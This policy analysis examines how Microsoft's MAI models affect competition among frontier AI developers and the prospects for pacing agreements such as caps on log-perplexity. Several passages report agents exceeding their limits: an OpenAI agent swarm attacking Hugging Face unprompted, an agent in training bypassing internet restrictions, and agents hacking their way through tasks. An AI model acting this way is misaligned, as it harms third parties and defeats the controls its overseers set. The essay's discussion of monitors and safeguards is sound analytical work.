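At its current lag, Microsoft looks more like the second follower. That conclusion is tentative, because a company that loses one round of AI development can compete again in the next. Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's research until about 2030, which gives it a better chance of jumping ahead than another developer with equally good models would have.

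### How leaders responded to earlier newcomers

Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest case of a newcomer speeding up a leader. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the newspaper reported that Google planned to show more than 20 new products that year, had a "green lane" to get them through ethics reviews faster, and was willing to reconsider how much risk to accept. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February. Bloomberg later reported that a Google manager had overruled staff who judged Bard not ready for release. Internal documents and employees' accounts tie these changes in speed and safety to a particular competitor.

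Google announced Bard a day before Microsoft presented a version of Bing built on OpenAI's technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then told The Verge, "I want people to know that we made them dance." So Microsoft could already make a rival hurry when it was only selling OpenAI's models, and it could still do so without the MAI program.

Microsoft could also make its suppliers compete with each other. In *Microsoft turns to Anthropic's AI for Visual Studio Code*, Jeffrey reported in September 2025 that Microsoft had chosen Claude over GPT-5 as the main model for paying users of its programming tool, because Claude did better in Microsoft's internal tests. OpenAI therefore had a reason to improve its coding models for Microsoft before MAI had a serious coding model.

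**OpenAI and DeepSeek.** In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 reasoning model at about a 27th of the price. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and promised to bring some releases forward. Days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model. Altman's statement is strong evidence that he felt pressure, but the release is weak evidence that OpenAI sped up, because the company had announced o3-mini in December and planned to release it around the end of January. DeepSeek probably influenced OpenAI's openness more than its speed. In February OpenAI began showing users more of its models' reasoning, and in August it published open-weight models.

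When Meta hired several OpenAI researchers for its superintelligence laboratory in June 2025, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff it felt as if someone had broken into their home, according to a memo that Wired published. He also said OpenAI was "recalibrating" pay. This is a well-documented reaction to a newcomer, but it concerns pay and doesn't show that OpenAI trained or released a model sooner.

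Elon Musk's xAI built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in a few months in 2024. That September, The Information reported that Altman had told Microsoft executives he was worried xAI would soon have more computing power than OpenAI. OpenAI announced its Stargate data-centre project the following January. Altman's worry may have contributed to the project, but OpenAI had wanted more compute for years and would probably have sought it anyway.

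Amazon's Nova models, which it announced in December 2024, are the closest parallel to Microsoft's program. Like Microsoft, Amazon is a large cloud company that owns part of a leading developer, Anthropic, and it promoted its own models mainly on price. Amazon continued to sell Claude alongside Nova. No developer is known to have responded to the launch with anything like Google's code red.

The leaders reacted most visibly when a newcomer matched or beat them at something they cared about, whatever its budget. ChatGPT threatened Google's search business, R1 came close to OpenAI's best released reasoning model, and Meta tried to hire OpenAI's staff. The leaders reacted to established rivals too. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on many tests, Altman declared a code red and delayed work on advertising to improve ChatGPT. Microsoft has done nothing comparable yet.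 MAI Code 2 comes closest, but at full price it would be only slightly cheaper than Sol, whereas R1 was far cheaper than any similar OpenAI model.

### How to tell whether a leader has reacted to Microsoft

In at least two cases, Microsoft reacted to its competitors. It launched its first Flash coding model in June and cut the price in August. Between those dates, OpenAI released a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and two Chinese developers released new models, as 24 Kanal notes. In November, Suleyman published Microsoft's log-perplexity scores only after OpenAI had published its own.

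Anthropic's prices are also evidence against a strong reaction to Microsoft, at least up to November. By Microsoft's figures, Opus 5.5 costs eight times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and performs only about 2% better. If Anthropic hadn't matched its closest rival's price, it had little reason to match a slightly lower one from Microsoft. Anthropic seems to sell Opus on quality, so a better model would put more pressure on it than a cheaper one.

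A leading developer's release soon after a Microsoft announcement is weak evidence of a response, because the leaders release models so often. Epoch AI counted 17 record-holding models up to June 2026, which arrived at a rate of about 0.6 a month. If new records arrived at random at that rate, a leader would set one within a month after about 45% of Microsoft's announcements, even if the announcements had no influence.

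Better evidence would be an internal memo, like the ones at Google, or an executive's statement naming Microsoft as the reason for bringing a release forward. If OpenAI or Anthropic cut the price of a small coding model soon after an MAI launch but left its other prices alone, that would also suggest a response to Microsoft, though Chinese developers compete for the same work. A prospectus for Anthropic's share sale would have to describe its main competitors and the risks to its revenue, so it could show how seriously the company takes Microsoft.

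Budgets would be harder to interpret. Every leading developer already wants more chips than it can get, so spending could rise for many reasons. A leader moving researchers or chips into cheap office and coding models, where Microsoft competes, would be stronger evidence.

Without such evidence, the case that Microsoft speeds up the leaders rests on economic theory and a few comparisons. These suggest that the effect is small while Microsoft stays five to nine months behind, and probably strongest on small, cheap models. The leaders would be much more likely to react if Microsoft trailed by two or three months on general ability.

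A change in safety testing would matter most, and OpenAI might disclose one publicly. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards its riskiest models need, so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. Microsoft could in principle meet that condition without leading on anything, if it released a dangerous enough model with weak protections. So far it has limited its most sensitive model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, to a small group of customers.

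## Does one more frontier developer make it harder to agree on limits?

OpenAI reserves the right to loosen its safeguards when a rival is careless, so limits that bind both companies would be useful to it. In the autumn of 2026, the industry began to argue publicly about such limits, usually under the name "pacing", which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. Microsoft's program matters here because a pacing agreement may need the consent of every capable developer.

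### Three proposals

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Two developments had persuaded him. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, without being told to. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months (TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*).

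The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the steps Amodei proposes. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, to check whether it follows its own safety rules. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, but he wasn't asking for a halt. He conceded some coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law.

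On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). None of these layers restricts how capable a model may be or how fast a company may improve it. The accord also has no penalties or timeline (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

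Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further on 22 November. He proposed that developers commit to limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross "until our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". His example of a milestone, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before answering. He expects new transformative capabilities once scores reach 0.68 to 0.70, but he didn't propose a first limit or a start date, according to do Rosario's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026).

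### What Microsoft has agreed to

By early December, Microsoft had responded warmly to two of the three proposals and had accepted a limit under none of them.

| Proposal | Microsoft's response | Known commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators | None |
| White House accord | Nadella attended the lunch but didn't sign | None |
| Pachocki's common limits | Suleyman supported the transparency and published a score | To share pre-training progress on a common test set |

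Nadella answered Amodei within a day. *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing* (Raj, 2026) reproduces his post, which combined a welcome with a call to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI". He added that control of superintelligence can't rest with a handful of companies. Sam Altman, by contrast, promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same access that Anthropic had offered.

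Two days later, the hosts of the All-In podcast asked Nadella whether developers really needed to slow down. According to the Chinese transcript in 林 (2026), *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型*, he answered that spreading the technology widely mattered most, and that this required competition. He also compared agents that hack their way through a task to a database with a bug that loses data. A company that finds such a bug stops and fixes it. The comparison is a good argument for a company to stop when its own system misbehaves, but Amodei and Pachocki want developers to hold back together, including those whose models haven't yet misbehaved.

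Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the accord, and nobody has published Microsoft's reason. The reason can't simply be that the accord was only for companies training the most advanced models, because Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the text and told reporters he meant it to be open to the whole industry, so Microsoft could presumably still sign.

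Microsoft's absence may matter more for later meetings than for the accord itself. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, and Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman sees talks on perplexity as a way to further those goals. If the six companies negotiate a cap in those meetings, they will do so without Microsoft.

### Publishing a score is not accepting a cap

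In his reply to Pachocki, Suleyman called coordination one of the hardest problems in AI safety and promised to report Microsoft's pre-training progress on a test set that Microsoft and OpenAI both keep out of their training data, according to IT之家's *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议* (2026). OpenAI had let Microsoft use its test for the 0.819 figure that Suleyman published for MAI-Base-2.

Microsoft deserves some credit for following OpenAI's example within about a day, before Anthropic or Google. A week later, Mowshowitz was still calling on those two, and on every other lab at the frontier or hoping to reach it, to publish their scores. He thinks the scores are worth publishing even if outsiders can't yet compare the labs, because the trend within one company's models is already informative. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, who hopes other companies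 will copy OpenAI. Sharing a test also takes some trust between Microsoft and OpenAI, since either could spoil it by training on the text.

But Microsoft gave up very little. The score was good publicity, because it put MAI-Base-2 close to the base of GPT-5.6 Sol. A cap would cost a company sales if it had to leave a better model untrained while customers were asking for one. Suleyman didn't accept a cap in his reply, and there was no specific one to accept.

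A company that publishes its model's log-perplexity to impress people wants the score to be as low as possible, but once the score counts towards a limit, the company would prefer a test on which its model does badly. It could also keep the score high by moving its improvements into post-training, since reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its log-perplexity. Somebody other than the developer would therefore have to choose and run the test. The embedded evaluators that Nadella welcomed could do this, but Microsoft hasn't promised to admit them. Suleyman is right to warn that scores from different labs aren't directly comparable, but any developer that wanted an exemption from a cap would start with the same argument.

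### When Microsoft would stop on its own

Microsoft has made promises about its own models that don't depend on what other companies do. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2025, it tracks whether models could help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or act with advanced autonomy, and it promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. Suleyman later made a similar pledge to stop work on any system that might "run away from us", but it doesn't define the warning signs.

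The framework's promise works only if Microsoft looks for such risks, and it released MAI-Thinking-1 without structured tests of dangerous capabilities. That model was some way behind the leaders, so the omission may have been harmless. MAI-Base-2 is a stronger starting point, and Microsoft's next base model will very probably score below 0.8, where Pachocki reports that transformative abilities in cybersecurity appeared. How thoroughly Microsoft tests the finished versions of those two models will be better evidence of its caution than anything it has written so far.

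In September Microsoft also published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. Under the Code, MAI models must accept interruption, correction and shutdown, and no customer can switch those rules off. A model should fail at a task rather than break a rule. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that the Code will guide models from 2027 and that Microsoft hasn't trained its current ones on it.

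Unlike a pacing agreement, which is about when a company must stop, these rules are about when a model must stop. They are still relevant to pacing because a pause is much easier to carry out on systems that don't resist it, but the Code doesn't commit Microsoft to any particular speed. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that Microsoft asked the public, among other questions, how to "continue to accelerate progress" within the necessary safety constraints. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that Suleyman called the Code "a warning shot" and said that labs should start coordinating on safety.

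GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that Microsoft agreed to give the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early versions of its models to test before release. This gives officials a chance to object, but the agreement as reported covers evaluation and doesn't give them the power to block a release.

### OpenAI paused while Microsoft trained

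OpenAI has already stopped some of its training, which is a small test of how Microsoft behaves when a leader pauses. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). In September an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI then paused further training, evaluation and other work in which its most capable models use tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

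Microsoft's pre-training run for MAI-Base-2 lasted 38 days and fell within August and September, so it must have begun by 24 August. OpenAI was still holding back its big run then, so Microsoft's run overlapped with that delay by at least a few days. If Microsoft started early in August, the overlap was several weeks.

A pause by one developer doesn't stop another. Microsoft continued its largest training run to date while its closest partner was dealing with a serious safety failure, and it may still have been training when Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" on 13 September.

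The overlap is not evidence that Microsoft undermined a pause, because there was no agreement to break and Amodei's essay came out after OpenAI's August pause had ended. OpenAI had also stopped a different kind of work. Its agents misbehaved while pursuing goals with tools, whereas a model in pre-training only predicts text and can't attack anyone. A company that followed Nadella's rule about bugs would have had no reason to stop pre-training.

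Nobody has reported that Microsoft chose the dates of its run because of OpenAI's trouble, or that OpenAI resumed sooner because Microsoft was training. Microsoft must have reserved the 16,000 chips well before the run. Even if OpenAI had stopped all its work for two weeks, Microsoft would have cut its five-to-nine-month lag by half a month.

### Does every added developer weaken a pause?

The simplest argument that it does is about probability. Suppose each of n developers keeps a promise to pause with probability p, independently of the others, and one breach ends the agreement. The chance that it holds is:

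chance = p^n

If each developer independently has a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the agreement holds 59% of the time with five developers, 53% with six, and 35% with ten. Checking also gets harder. If every developer inspects all the others, adding a sixth developer raises the number of pairs from 10 to 15. With a team of evaluators embedded at each developer, the number of teams rises only from five to six, which is a practical reason to prefer embedded evaluators.

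It is too strong to assume that developers decide independently whether to keep their promises, or that one breach ends the agreement. A company is more willing to hold back when it sees others doing so, and the effect of a breach depends on how far the company responsible is behind.

If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped completely, a developer seven months behind would catch up in about seven months. If they only halved their speed, it would take about 14. So the leaders could pause briefly and keep their lead whatever Microsoft does, but the year or two that Amodei wants would be too long if it means a full stop. That was true before MAI existed, because Google, Meta and several Chinese developers were already five to ten months behind in Epoch AI's June snapshot. Microsoft would shorten the time the leaders could safely pause only if it were the closest developer outside the agreement.

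China is currently a bigger obstacle than another developer. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused a slowdown and that Xi Jinping, China's president, dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook". He also thinks others will struggle to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, an agreement between those two would matter most, and Microsoft could be left out for now.

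Microsoft's consent matters less if limits come from a law, because a voluntary pact needs each company's signature, while a regulator only has to inspect one more company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) turned to principles for legislation and argued that when a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, much depends on how each trains and tests its models, and on whether it holds one back when something looks wrong. On that view, another developer adds risk even if every pause holds, because it makes those choices separately. Trump opposes broad restrictions, but do Rosario reports that the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections may revive the debate in Congress.

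### What a follower gains from a limit

Microsoft may also be more willing than a leading developer to accept a limit, because a shared limit would let it catch up. Suppose developers agreed on 0.70, the upper end of the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities. OpenAI's unreleased model is at 0.732, and at OpenAI's recent rate of 0.014 a month it would reach the limit around the end of January 2027. Microsoft, improving by 0.013 a month from 0.819 in September, would reach it around June. OpenAI would have to wait four or five months while Microsoft's base models caught up. Without a limit, OpenAI would be at about 0.64 by June, still well ahead.

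The leaders could therefore adopt such a ceiling without Microsoft and use the months until June to get the company to join. They would need to succeed by then, because Microsoft would pass them if it stayed outside the agreement.

Companies with equal base models could still have unequal products. OpenAI could spend the waiting time on post-training, where it already seems to have its biggest advantage over Microsoft, unless the "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal covered that work too.

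A limit on speed would be much worse for Microsoft than a ceiling on ability. If every developer had to halve its rate of improvement, the gap in ability would stay the same, but Microsoft would need 14 months instead of 7 to reach OpenAI's current level. It would then miss its target of state-of-the-art models by 2027. This may be why Nadella insists that a handful of companies can't be in charge. A developer in fifth or sixth place has good reason to ask who sets the limit and what kind it is.

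Outside critics are also suspicious of the leaders. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. If a follower like Microsoft supported a limit, the limit would look less like a way to protect the leaders' position. Microsoft's support wouldn't answer the objection to self-regulation, though, because Microsoft is part of the same industry.

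Hindustan Times names Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models as the companies that might not accept a perplexity cap. Microsoft has competitive reasons both to accept one and to reject it. In Hindustan Times' *Microsoft's Satya Nadella*, a Wall Street Journal interview from June, Nadella criticised AI companies that demand vast resources for limitless expansion. Microsoft was promoting cheaper models at the time, and a cap on the most capable models would suit a company selling cheaper, good-enough ones. It would suit Suleyman less once his team had caught up and wanted to take the lead.

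### Owning part of OpenAI

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI gives it a reason to prefer a common limit to a pause by OpenAI alone. If OpenAI paused alone and lost customers, Microsoft would bear about 27% of the lost profit, based on its last published share. Its own models would have to win enough business to offset that loss, and Anthropic and Google are better placed to win those customers. If every developer stopped at the same level, OpenAI would lose fewer customers to rivals, and MAI would still catch up.

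Microsoft's stake in OpenAI also gives it something to lose from any limit. If a cap made investors value OpenAI 10% below its October 2025 valuation, Microsoft would lose $13.5 billion on paper, about 185 times the rent it gave up to train MAI-Base-2. OpenAI would probably also need less computing power from Azure. But a cap could save OpenAI a great deal of money on training, so its value wouldn't necessarily fall.

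All of these interests except the wish to catch up would exist even if Microsoft had never trained a frontier model. An agreement would then need one fewer signature, and Microsoft would have no large pre-training runs to limit, but it would still have money at stake, influence in Washington, and control over who trains on its chips. In *微软CEO深度访谈：过度依赖OpenAI曾让公司陷入被动，软件“未死”但传统SaaS已到转折点*, 卜 reports Nadella's statement that Microsoft turned down "easy money" from new AI labs that wanted to rent raw GPUs, partly to keep capacity for its own research. Without the MAI program, Microsoft might have rented some of those chips to the new labs, and one of them might have become the extra developer that a pause had to include.
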